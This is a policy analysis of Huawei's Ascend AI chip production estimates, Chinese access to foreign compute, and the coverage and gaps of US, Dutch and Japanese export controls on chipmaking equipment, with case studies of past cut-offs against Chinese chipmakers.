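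Huawei gave no production figures at its annual conference in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026), its rotating chairman, David Wang, said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, to more than 370 customers. He did not say how many chips the supernodes contained. He also said the Ascend 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

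Prices give a better idea of what is scarce. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports smaller increases for the other two chips. The 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, and a board with a 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Only the 950DT depends on newly made HBM, so a shortage of HBM would explain its larger increase. Strong demand may also have contributed. The AI developer DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

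### Why other estimates are lower

Public estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000 chips. The lowest is a June 2025 estimate from the US Department of Commerce, reported by McGuire. The estimates differ partly because they count different things.

| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips made by China |
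| Gulf News | 2025 | about 300,000 | Ascend 910Cs |
| Gulf News | 2025 | up to 1 million | Ascend logic dies, including stock |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | all Ascend chips |
| Gulf News | 2026 | up to 1.6 million | Ascend logic dies, including stock |
| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million | all Huawei AI chips, middle scenario |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | all Ascend chips |

In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, McGuire defended the government's figure of 200,000. He thought officials probably had good reason for publishing it, and he argued that Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 was "in the same ballpark." But Bloomberg's figure covers only 910Cs. Those would use 600,000 of the 1 million dies in the same story, leaving enough for 400,000 single-die 910Bs. The total would be about 700,000 chips, much closer to the 805,000 of Patel and colleagues than to 200,000.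 Bloomberg's figure for the 910C alone is still less than half the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues give.

McGuire later wrote that SemiAnalysis also expected only 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025. This appears to be a mistake, because SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for 2025 and forecast 250,000–300,000 for 2026. McGuire's "aggressive" scenario, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, is therefore about the same as the central estimates of both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI.

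The Commerce Department's figure may cover only some of the chips. It matches the 200,000 910Cs that Huawei told customers in 2025 it could sell them by the end of the year. Huawei reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The department's figure could also be an estimate of chips with dies from SMIC, leaving out those with dies from TSMC. Either would explain the low number, but both are guesses.

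Bloomberg reported that Huawei's own target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, which is enough for only 700,000 finished chips: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip that Bloomberg's sources thought would have four. Epoch AI's estimate requires nearly twice as many dies but a similar number of wafers, because most of those dies are for the Ascend 950, whose dies are smaller.

Huawei's expected revenue also supports an estimate of around a million or more chips for 2026. The company expects $12 billion from AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, or 84 billion yuan at about 7 yuan to the dollar. If the average price was between the 60,000 yuan of a 950PR and the 90,000 yuan of a 910C at the start of the year, it would have to sell between 930,000 and 1.4 million chips. Price increases since then would lower that range,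 while chips Huawei keeps for itself would add to total production.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are just under 4% of that, and would be no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with the roughly 80% implied by its specifications.

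People in Washington often cite a lower figure from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which estimated that China would make only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. According to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, this is based on Huawei making the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and the United States 6.89 million. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's output would be roughly 155,000–400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The American total would be about 17 million, which is also less than Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia alone, so China's share is lower only because IFP expects Huawei to make much less.

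IAPS cites the same 1–2% as evidence that the controls on chipmaking equipment are highly effective. The controls do explain much of the difference in quality. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, twice as many as SMIC's N+3, which doesn't use EUV. The controls explain less of the difference in quantity. If memory limited Huawei in 2026, the ban on selling finished HBM to China affected the number of chips more directly than any restriction on SMIC's tools, though restrictions on tools for making HBM may also have slowed CXMT.

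Epoch AI also calculated that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% by 2028, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. In this forecast, CXMT's HBM capacity grows to 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But Huawei's share of Chinese HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and Nvidia's chips keep improving.

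Nvidia is forecast to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and to pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, its lead in memory is forecast to shrink to 11 times and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times.

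If Chinese memory production grows this fast, restrictions on logic tools could matter more later in the decade. Huawei could respond to Nvidia's lead by using more logic silicon per gigabyte of memory. It would then need more wafers from SMIC, which could move the bottleneck from memory to logic. Packaging could also become the bottleneck, since larger packages with more dies are more likely to fail. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts that neither logic nor packaging becomes the bottleneck before 2029, so it describes the forecasts as upper bounds on what Huawei could make from domestic memory.

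Epoch AI modeled a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 in which Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Computing power from abroad

Chinese companies also get computing power from foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8–4.8 million. Chips from Chinese designers provide about 904,000 of this, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei. Legal imports add 460,000, smuggled chips 452,000, and foreign data centers that Chinese companies use remotely about 1,026,000. Corvino also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing power China's AI services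 need, but that figure assumes the chips are in use 20% of the time. Assuming 40% would roughly halve it.

Smuggling may be larger than ChinaTalk estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented computing power is the hardest to measure. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026), King calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. Legal imports could also grow quickly if both governments allowed them. In January 2026 the United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million, according to IFP. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so those orders amount to more than twice Huawei's expected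 output for the year. But as of June, Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy the chips the United States had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

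## What current equipment controls cover and what they leave open

Most American controls on chipmaking tools are license requirements. A company that wants to ship a restricted tool to China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and BIS often presumes it will refuse. A sale can need a license because of the tool itself, the buyer or the kind of chips the buyer makes. If none of these conditions applies, a Chinese fab can still buy a wide range of foreign machines.

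### What makes a license necessary

Countrywide controls apply to a tool regardless of who in China is buying it. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send China certain tools for making advanced chips, as well as sophisticated components designed specially for those tools. BIS added to the list in 2023. In December 2024 it introduced controls on 24 types of tool and three types of related software, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), though some of these controls apply only to certain buyers. McGuire considers countrywide controls relatively easy to implement because they give Chinese companies far fewer chances to pass tools to one another.

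The Entity List restricts sales according to the buyer, so selling to a listed company may require a license even for tools that its unlisted competitors can buy without one. Fujian Jinhua became the first Chinese chipmaker on the list in 2018, and SMIC followed in 2020. In December 2024 BIS added 140 more entities, including most of China's toolmakers.

BIS also controls sales based on how the buyer will use the tool. The main regulation is titled *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It requires a license for any item under US jurisdiction, however basic, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced ones. For logic chips, "advanced" means 16 or 14 nanometers and below. An exporter that doesn't know whether the facility makes advanced chips still needs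 a license for chipmaking equipment and materials. These requirements mostly don't apply to packaging plants, because the regulation doesn't count assembly and packaging as production unless they change the chip's technology level.

A separate rule bars Americans and American companies from servicing any equipment at an advanced Chinese fab without a license, even if the equipment is Dutch or Japanese. According to McGuire, all American toolmakers responded by ending on-site and remote support for those fabs.

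### Tools made outside the United States

The United States controls some foreign-made chipmaking tools through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. BIS added two versions of the rule for chipmaking tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One extends the countrywide controls to advanced tools shipped to China from other countries. The other covers a much wider range of tools and parts, but only when a company with a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List is involved in the sale. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* (December 2024) reports that sixteen companies received that mark at first, including several SMIC subsidiaries, fabs linked to Huawei and the memory maker XMC.

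Both versions apply if American technology went into the tool's design or into the main equipment of the plant that built it. They also apply if the tool contains anything made in such a plant, which is the broadest test. Modern tools contain computer chips, and BIS presumes that every chip factory uses at least one American machine. Suppose a company in Singapore designs an etching machine itself and builds it without American parts, but the control board has one Taiwanese chip. The company would probably need a US license to sell that machine to a Footnote 5 fab, unless Singapore adopted equivalent controls.

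BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the grounds that their governments belong to international export control agreements and can restrict important tools themselves. ASML and Tokyo Electron can therefore ship from those two countries without US approval.

The exemption has limits. For example, US export category 3B993 covers "node-agnostic" tools (those that can make both older and advanced chips) and tools that improve multipatterning on DUV scanners. A Dutch company selling one of these tools to a Footnote 5 fab still needs a US license if it ships the tool from a country, such as Malaysia, that is not on a US list of close partners. It also needs a license to transfer the tool from one user to another inside China. But a tool in a Chinese warehouse can move to the fab that originally ordered it without a new license.

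### How the Dutch and Japanese rules compare

In November 2025 McGuire, a critic who wants stricter controls, compared the American rules with those of the allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. He found that the three governments' countrywide lists of advanced tools largely match, and Rhodium Group agrees. The main differences are in how the governments treat advanced fabs and Chinese toolmakers.

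| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools restricted for all of China | EUV scanners and other tools needed for advanced chips, but not all immersion scanners | Largely the same tools, with the same gap for immersion scanners |
| Buyers with advanced fabs | All tools, however basic | Some additional advanced tools, but not basic ones |
| Servicing | No support by Americans at advanced fabs without a license | Largely unrestricted |
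| Components | License needed for sales to most Chinese toolmakers | Restricted only if specially designed for a tool on the countrywide list |

Rhodium Group expected the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules, perhaps quietly, soon after the United States did so in December 2024. McGuire's comparison shows that most of the difference between their rules and the American ones remained almost a year later. This difference also affected sales. McGuire cites the House Select Committee's finding that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese buyers that American companies could not freely supply more than tripled from 2022 to 2024. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

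### Immersion scanners for unlisted buyers

All three governments still allow some Chinese companies to buy immersion scanners. The best-known is ASML's NXT:1980, which has needed a Dutch export license since September 2024. But more than a year later, McGuire wrote that Dutch rules still permitted sales of the DUV machines China uses for advanced chips. American regulations require a license for these scanners only when they are going to certain fabs.

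A Chinese company that makes 28-nanometer chips can buy an immersion scanner that can also be used to make 7-nanometer chips. Chinese purchases of immersion scanners rose from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022 to about 90 in 2024, according to McGuire. He thinks most of them go to SMIC, Huawei and China's other leading chipmakers, but he doesn't give a breakdown by buyer. Fabs also use immersion scanners to make older chips, so some of the increase must reflect real expansion in that production.

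### Affiliates and neighboring fabs

An Entity List entry covers only the units it names, according to the Congressional Research Service. Huawei and SMIC both have fabs that BIS has not named. For Huawei, McGuire cites Jing Peng Hi-Tech, Dongguan Guangmao and Wuhan CXT as examples, and he says unlisted fabs are often across the street from listed ones. SMIC has unlisted fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly described as 28-nanometer projects. McGuire thinks they are working on much denser chips, though he doesn't describe the evidence. CXMT, Huawei's main hope for domestic HBM, was not on the list at all.

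Unlisted companies can also buy tools for listed ones. In September 2025 BIS added several companies to the list after accusing them of supplying restricted tools to SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Some Chinese chipmakers have built a fab for older chips beside an advanced one and connected the two with a "wafer bridge," according to Rhodium Group. Tools bought for the older-chip fab can then process wafers for the advanced one. BIS normally treats each building as a separate facility. Since December 2024 it has treated connected buildings as one if wafers can move between them during production, unless the exporter shows that the destination building doesn't make advanced chips. An unconnected fab across the street still counts as separate.

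In September 2025, BIS tried to cover affiliates more generally with a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, so it would no longer have to find and name each subsidiary. Applied Materials expected the rule to reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million, according to TrendForce's *Latest U.S. Export Curbs on Chinese Blacklisted Subsidiaries Could Cost Applied Materials* (2025). That is small compared with the more than $20 billion of tools that Applied, Lam and KLA together sold to China in 2024.

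BIS published its rule expanding end-user controls to affiliates on September 30, 2025, and suspended it for a year from November 10. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

The delay is part of a trade truce between the United States and China, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China made a similar concession at the same time, extending its suspension of measures against 11 American entities by two months from November 10 (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026).

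Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would not cover some important fabs. It would not apply to CXMT's subsidiaries, because CXMT itself is not on the Entity List. It would also not apply to a fab that Huawei finances and directs if local governments or other investors own most of it. BIS would still have to add such companies to the list by name.

### Permissive licenses

Some listed companies can still get licenses fairly easily. According to McGuire, SMIC's units in Suzhou, Tianjin and Hong Kong, its holding company and XMC are subject to more permissive licensing policies than their parent companies, so they can keep receiving equipment. XMC's policy matters for Ascend because XMC may supply some of the 950DT's HBM.

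American rules also become more lenient where allied rules are weak. BIS normally presumes it will deny a license for an advanced Chinese fab, but it decides case by case if a foreign company offers a tool that does the same job and needs no US license. It does the same for Footnote 5 companies unless their entry on the list says otherwise. For example, if Tokyo Electron may sell SMIC a basic cleaning machine, Lam can cite that when it applies for a license to sell a similar one.

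BIS also created a license exception in December 2024 for restricted companies' fabs that make only older chips. Only one company qualified at first. Its suppliers can ship ordinary tools without a license, but not advanced or node-agnostic ones. The suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, report each installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab is not using the tools for advanced chips. BIS expected 306 advance notices a year, which suggests it anticipated substantial trade.

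According to McGuire, five Chinese chipmakers now under comprehensive US restrictions were among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. Some of those sales probably came before the restrictions, so sales figures alone do not show how lenient BIS has been. For example, BIS targeted one of the five, the Huawei-linked memory company SwaySure, in its December 2024 listings.

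### Allied servicing and components

SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometer production line, can no longer get any American technology. It still receives tools and maintenance from allied countries, according to McGuire, and companies from those countries keep staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs. Washington can't simply extend its servicing ban to foreigners because, as Rhodium Group notes, BIS has no "foreign persons" rule to match its power over Americans. BIS can restrict foreign-made parts through the foreign direct product rules, but the exemption for allied countries limits this for Dutch and Japanese companies.

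Chinese toolmakers also benefit from differences between American and Japanese controls. Naura, which makes deposition, etching and cleaning machines, has been on the Entity List since December 2024, so American companies need a license to sell it components. A Japanese supplier of vacuum pumps or power supplies usually doesn't need one from its own government. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept such parts from several suppliers, according to McGuire, and Japan and the United States are the two largest sources. The broader foreign direct product rule doesn't close this gap, because BIS gave the Footnote 5 mark mainly to fabs and research centers, not to most toolmakers.

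Rhodium Group doubted that the listings would hold Chinese toolmakers back much. These companies had spent years stockpiling components and reducing their dependence on American suppliers. BIS had also been slow to restrict some of them. Until December 2024, AMEC, a leading maker of etching machines, had trusted-buyer status that let it import certain controlled goods without individual licenses.

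### The letters about Hua Hong

In April 2026 the Commerce Department stopped some tool shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, without publishing a new rule. It sent letters about two sites, Fab 6 and Fab 8a, to at least a handful of American suppliers, according to Reuters' *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* (2026). Reuters' sources believed Applied Materials, Lam and KLA were among the recipients. Fab 6, in Shanghai, belongs to Hua Hong's Huali unit, and sources believed Fab 8a was still under construction.

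Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. One provision authorizing such letters is in the end-use regulation, though Reuters doesn't say which provision the department used. BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for a particular sale to a particular buyer because the risk that the goods will help produce advanced chips is too great. An official can do this orally if a written notice follows within two working days. The requirement binds only the companies that BIS informs, but companies that get no letter must still obey the general rules.

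A letter is useful when a supplier can plausibly claim ignorance. Huali's website describes Fab 6 as a 28- and 22-nanometer plant, but Reuters reported that Huali had begun developing 7-nanometer chips there in 2025 with help from the toolmaker SiCarrier. Reuters also reported that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. After receiving a letter, a supplier can no longer rely on the website's description.

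Huali planned to start with a capacity of a few thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2026. If that means 3,000 a month, all used for Ascend 950 dies, a year's wafers would supply about 910,000 chips at 0.26 defects per square centimeter, or 350,000 at 0.5, before packaging losses. A new process could easily have a defect density higher than either of these. Even so, a second source of this size would be significant compared with the 1.5 million chips expected for 2026.

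The letters may only slow Hua Hong down. Reuters noted that the company might be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Hua Hong was not on the Entity List when McGuire reviewed the gaps in November 2025, and the broader foreign direct product rule doesn't apply to it without a Footnote 5 designation. McGuire welcomed the letters but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

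In September 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Applied Materials an "is-informed" letter requiring licenses for certain shipments, according to the law firm Fenwick. In February 2026, Applied and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle allegations that they had shipped restricted tools to a Chinese company without authorization. The research company Kharon identifies the buyer as SMIC and the penalty as the second largest BIS had ever imposed. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, reports that BIS cited evidence that Applied had evaded controls after receiving the letter. Fenwick reads the case to mean that assembling and testing a tool abroad may not free it from American controls if most of its content is American.

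Letters can also temporarily substitute for rules. In 2022 the Commerce Department used them to restrict AI chips from Nvidia and AMD and tools from Applied, Lam and KLA, then turned the restrictions into regulations that also covered other companies. According to Reuters, the Trump administration has used letters fairly often but has not always followed them with regulations. A rule of November 19, 2026, changed controls on AI chips, data centers and contract chipmakers' checks on their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists nothing new on chipmaking tools among the main changes.

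### Oversights and deliberate limits

BIS deliberately left much of the tool trade open. Its December 2024 rule described the controls as "calibrated" to affect advanced chips without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains, and acknowledged that this made them more complex. According to McGuire, the Biden administration could have blocked sales to China of nearly every chipmaking tool in the world, because nearly all contain American technology, but it preferred a narrower approach negotiated with allies. Rhodium Group interprets the exemption for allies as also a way to pressure them, because Washington could withdraw it if their own controls fell short.

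CXMT's absence from the Entity List also looks deliberate. Rhodium Group thought BIS was relying on the countrywide rule to keep CXMT from getting the etching machines it needed for HBM, and noted that CXMT was a major customer of Western toolmakers.

BIS noticed other gaps and tried to close them. According to McGuire, it created the 2024 foreign direct product rules after learning that toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries were supplying fabs that their parent companies could not. BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM that year. The old definition set a half-pitch threshold of 18 nanometers, and a memory maker could store more data in the same area without crossing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, CXMT had reportedly recalculated its chips' features to stay outside the controls. The new definition covers DRAM with a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers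 or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. The density threshold also covers HBM because its dies are stacked.

The omission of unlisted affiliates may have been an oversight until September 2025, when BIS issued a rule that would cover many of them. BIS has since chosen to suspend that rule. Critics such as McGuire call all of these gaps loopholes because Chinese companies can exploit a deliberate exemption as easily as a drafting error.

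According to Rhodium Group, toolmakers generally attribute their large sales to China to Chinese investment in older chips, which the rules permit. China was indeed preparing to add more capacity for such chips than the rest of the world combined. But Rhodium Group found in customs data that the average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200% from early 2022 to early 2024, while ASML's average price worldwide for machines other than EUV rose by only about 20%. Chinese buyers had therefore shifted toward more advanced machines. This shows that much of the equipment sold for older chips could also make advanced ones. It doesn't prove that buyers wanted the machines for 7-nanometer chips, because a new 28-nanometer fab also needs immersion scanners.

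## How fast earlier equipment cut-offs took effect

Since 2018, governments have cut Chinese chipmakers off from foreign equipment or support at least six times. The cut-off that took effect fastest led a memory maker to plan a shutdown within five months, while the effect of refusing EUV machines took years to appear. The table leaves out the April 2026 letters about Hua Hong, which are too recent to judge.

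| Cut-off | Announced | In force | First measurable effect | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List | October 29, 2018 | October 30, 2018 | Partner's engineers left within about three months; production due to stop in March 2019 | Little; the company nearly went out of business |
| Dutch refusal of EUV machines | July 2019, by press accounts | At once | None on output at the time | SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV by 2021 or 2022, but has not matched TSMC's 5 nm |
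| SMIC on the Entity List | December 2020 | December 2020 | Refusal of most licenses for its advanced fabs, from August 2021 | Capacity kept growing; 7 nm phone chip in August 2023 |
| US support for advanced fabs, including YMTC | October 7, 2022 | October 2022 | US engineers began leaving YMTC within a week | New advanced memory chip by late 2023; third in world shipments by mid-2026 |
| Dutch and Japanese tool rules | June 2023 (Netherlands) | July 2023 (Japan); September 2023 to January 2024 (Netherlands) | Orders for ASML's newest immersion scanners fell to zero in 2024 | Orders for an older model nearly tripled the same year |
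| Foreign direct product rule for tools | December 2, 2024 | December 2024 | Possible dip in sales to restricted companies by March or April 2025 | Unclear |

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a new DRAM maker. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity List* (2018) justified the sales ban on the unusual ground that the company's future output, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. Jinhua had one day's notice. It had begun trial production that year in an almost complete $5.65 billion fab, according to the South China Morning Post. Most of its equipment came from Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*.

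Jinhua also depended on about 300 engineers from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. More than 200 of them soon went home, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, and Jinhua planned to stop production by March 2019 because it was running out of imported materials. So the fab failed for lack of staff and supplies long before its machines could have worn out.

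The ban may not have been the only cause. Micron, an American memory maker, alleged that engineers who had joined UMC from a company Micron had acquired passed technology to Jinhua. That allegation gave UMC its own reason to leave. Chinese DRAM production continued without Jinhua, and CXMT became the country's largest producer.

### The withdrawal from YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's leading maker of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, and its subsidiary XMC is one of Huawei's possible suppliers of HBM. Within a week of the October 2022 American ban on supporting advanced Chinese fabs, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were withdrawing staff from YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls* reported that they also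 stopped supporting YMTC's existing tools and suspended the installation of new ones. YMTC let several core employees with US citizenship resign.

The rules affected toolmakers almost as quickly. Applied Materials estimated that the rules would cut its sales by about $400 million in the quarter then under way, according to S&P Global. That was roughly 6% of what it would otherwise have sold.

In December 2022 the United States added YMTC to the Entity List, which meant that licences to supply it with anything under American jurisdiction would normally be refused. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers YMTC the clearest test of what American controls can do without allies. According to CSIS's 2023 paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the company had to abandon plans for a NAND chip with 232 layers of memory cells,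 "perhaps only temporarily."

The effect on YMTC was temporary. In November 2023, *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), a Rhodium Group analysis, listed a new YMTC memory chip among the breakthroughs China had made despite the controls. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* (2022) had suggested that YMTC's attempt to catch up with its rivals might fail under tougher restrictions. Washington tightened its restrictions a month after that article, but YMTC still supplied 14% of the world's NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026 and ranked third, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). It aims to be first by the end of 2027, according to Wang's *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027 as parent seeks US$5 billion IPO* (2026).

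YMTC's shipments are better evidence of the controls' effect than its profits, because it could not have increased shipments without working machines. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 5.45% in 2023 to 35.3% in 2025 and almost 77% in early 2026, according to it-daily's *Ambitious growth plans ahead of IPO*. But Caixin Global (2026) attributes the surge in earnings to a worldwide memory shortage caused by AI.

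YMTC recovered partly because it had prepared. According to CSIS, more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers had worked full time since 2019, over three years before the controls, to remove American technology from its supply chain. YMTC also had American machines it had already bought, government subsidies, Chinese tools that were improving, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers that could still sell to it.

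### EUV and the SMIC listing

ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC was planning to develop an EUV process with European laboratories, when the Dutch government blocked the shipments. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), citing Reuters, dates the cancellation of SMIC's export license to July 2019, although CSIS's 2023 paper puts the informal agreement behind the refusal in early 2020. No Chinese fab lost output, because none had an EUV machine. By July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, SMIC was using multipatterning to make and sell 7-nanometer chips for mining cryptocurrency, which are easier to make than phone processors.

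The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but told officials to presume denial of export licenses only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below. As CSIS points out, almost no tool is used only for those chips. Fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move from 14 nanometers to a finer node. SMIC could therefore keep buying most of the equipment for a 7-nanometer line, though the Dutch were already blocking sales of EUV machines.

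Between November 2020 and April 2021, US officials granted SMIC's suppliers 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites. Suppliers do not have to use the full value of a license, so actual sales were probably lower. CSIS's industry sources said officials became much stricter after August 2021 and denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs.

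The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licensing records from two toolmakers. From 2021 to 2024, BIS approved 110 of one company's applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates and denied 22. It approved 39 of the other company's applications and denied 5. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced, but the tools aren't identified in the records.

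American toolmakers could also avoid the license requirement by shipping from factories abroad. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times the value of equipment exported from the United States to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024.

SMIC's capacity grew throughout. Its first advanced fab, SN1, could process 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2020. In 2023 an industry source told CSIS that SN1 and its neighbor SN2 had a combined capacity of 35,000, about a third of it, or roughly 12,000, for 7-nanometer chips. Patel and colleagues estimated 7-nanometer capacity at 45,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025. If both figures are right, SMIC almost quadrupled its 7-nanometer capacity in about two years, under much stricter American rules than those of 2020. The House Select Committee nevertheless describes the growth of China's advanced logic capacity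 since the listing as limited.

SMIC may still have grown more slowly than it would have without controls. It had planned for SN1 alone to reach 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2022, and for SN2 to add another 35,000 later. If the industry source's figure is right, SMIC missed the first target, though CSIS itself thought SN1 had probably met it.

The rules of October 2022 stopped American shipments to both fabs, and US officials hoped to push Chinese chipmakers back to technology older than 14 nanometers. Ten months later Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometer SMIC processor. CSIS attributes this largely to timing, since SMIC had been developing the process since at least early 2020 and already owned nearly all the machines it needed. Non-American advisers also kept helping after the Americans left.

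### The buying surge

Chinese companies had plenty of warning, because Washington had said from 2022 that it would update its controls every year. The Dutch government announced its rule in June 2023 and brought it into force in September, but let ASML complete deliveries under existing licenses until January 1, 2024. Japan's rule took effect in late July 2023. That June and July, China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to customs data that CSIS cites from the *Financial Times*.

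The fullest account of the surge comes from the House Select Committee. Over 11 months its staff collected sales records from the five largest toolmakers, covering fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. They converted euros and yen to dollars at fixed rates, so currency swings do not distort the growth figures. However, the companies' fiscal years don't line up, and the committee did not audit the records, most of which are not public.

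Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024. This was 66% more than in 2022, which implies a 2022 total of about $23 billion. China's share of the companies' revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the 2024 spending.

Lithography purchases rose faster still. China bought 26% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. It bought about 90 machines in 2024, four and a half to six years' worth at the earlier rate of 15–20 a year. The Dutch rule cut Chinese orders for the models it covered, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, to zero that year, but orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

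CSIS interprets the surge as Chinese chipmakers stockpiling equipment they would otherwise have bought later. Toolmakers' remarks support this. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the equipment they had bought, which means many of the machines were probably not yet installed. A Lam executive also described customers building up inventory.

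Some toolmakers gave the House Select Committee another explanation. They said customers outside China cut investment in 2023, which let toolmakers ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Both causes probably contributed, but delayed orders can't easily explain why purchases of one scanner model nearly tripled just after the Dutch restricted its successors.

### Sales to restricted companies

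The committee also examined sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List or on either of two other US government lists of companies linked to China's military, plus their known affiliates. Many of these sales were legal and needed no license. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies that were restricted at the time of sale fell by 56% from 2022 to 2024, to $786 million. In 2024, ASML sold such companies $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, together more than five times the American total.

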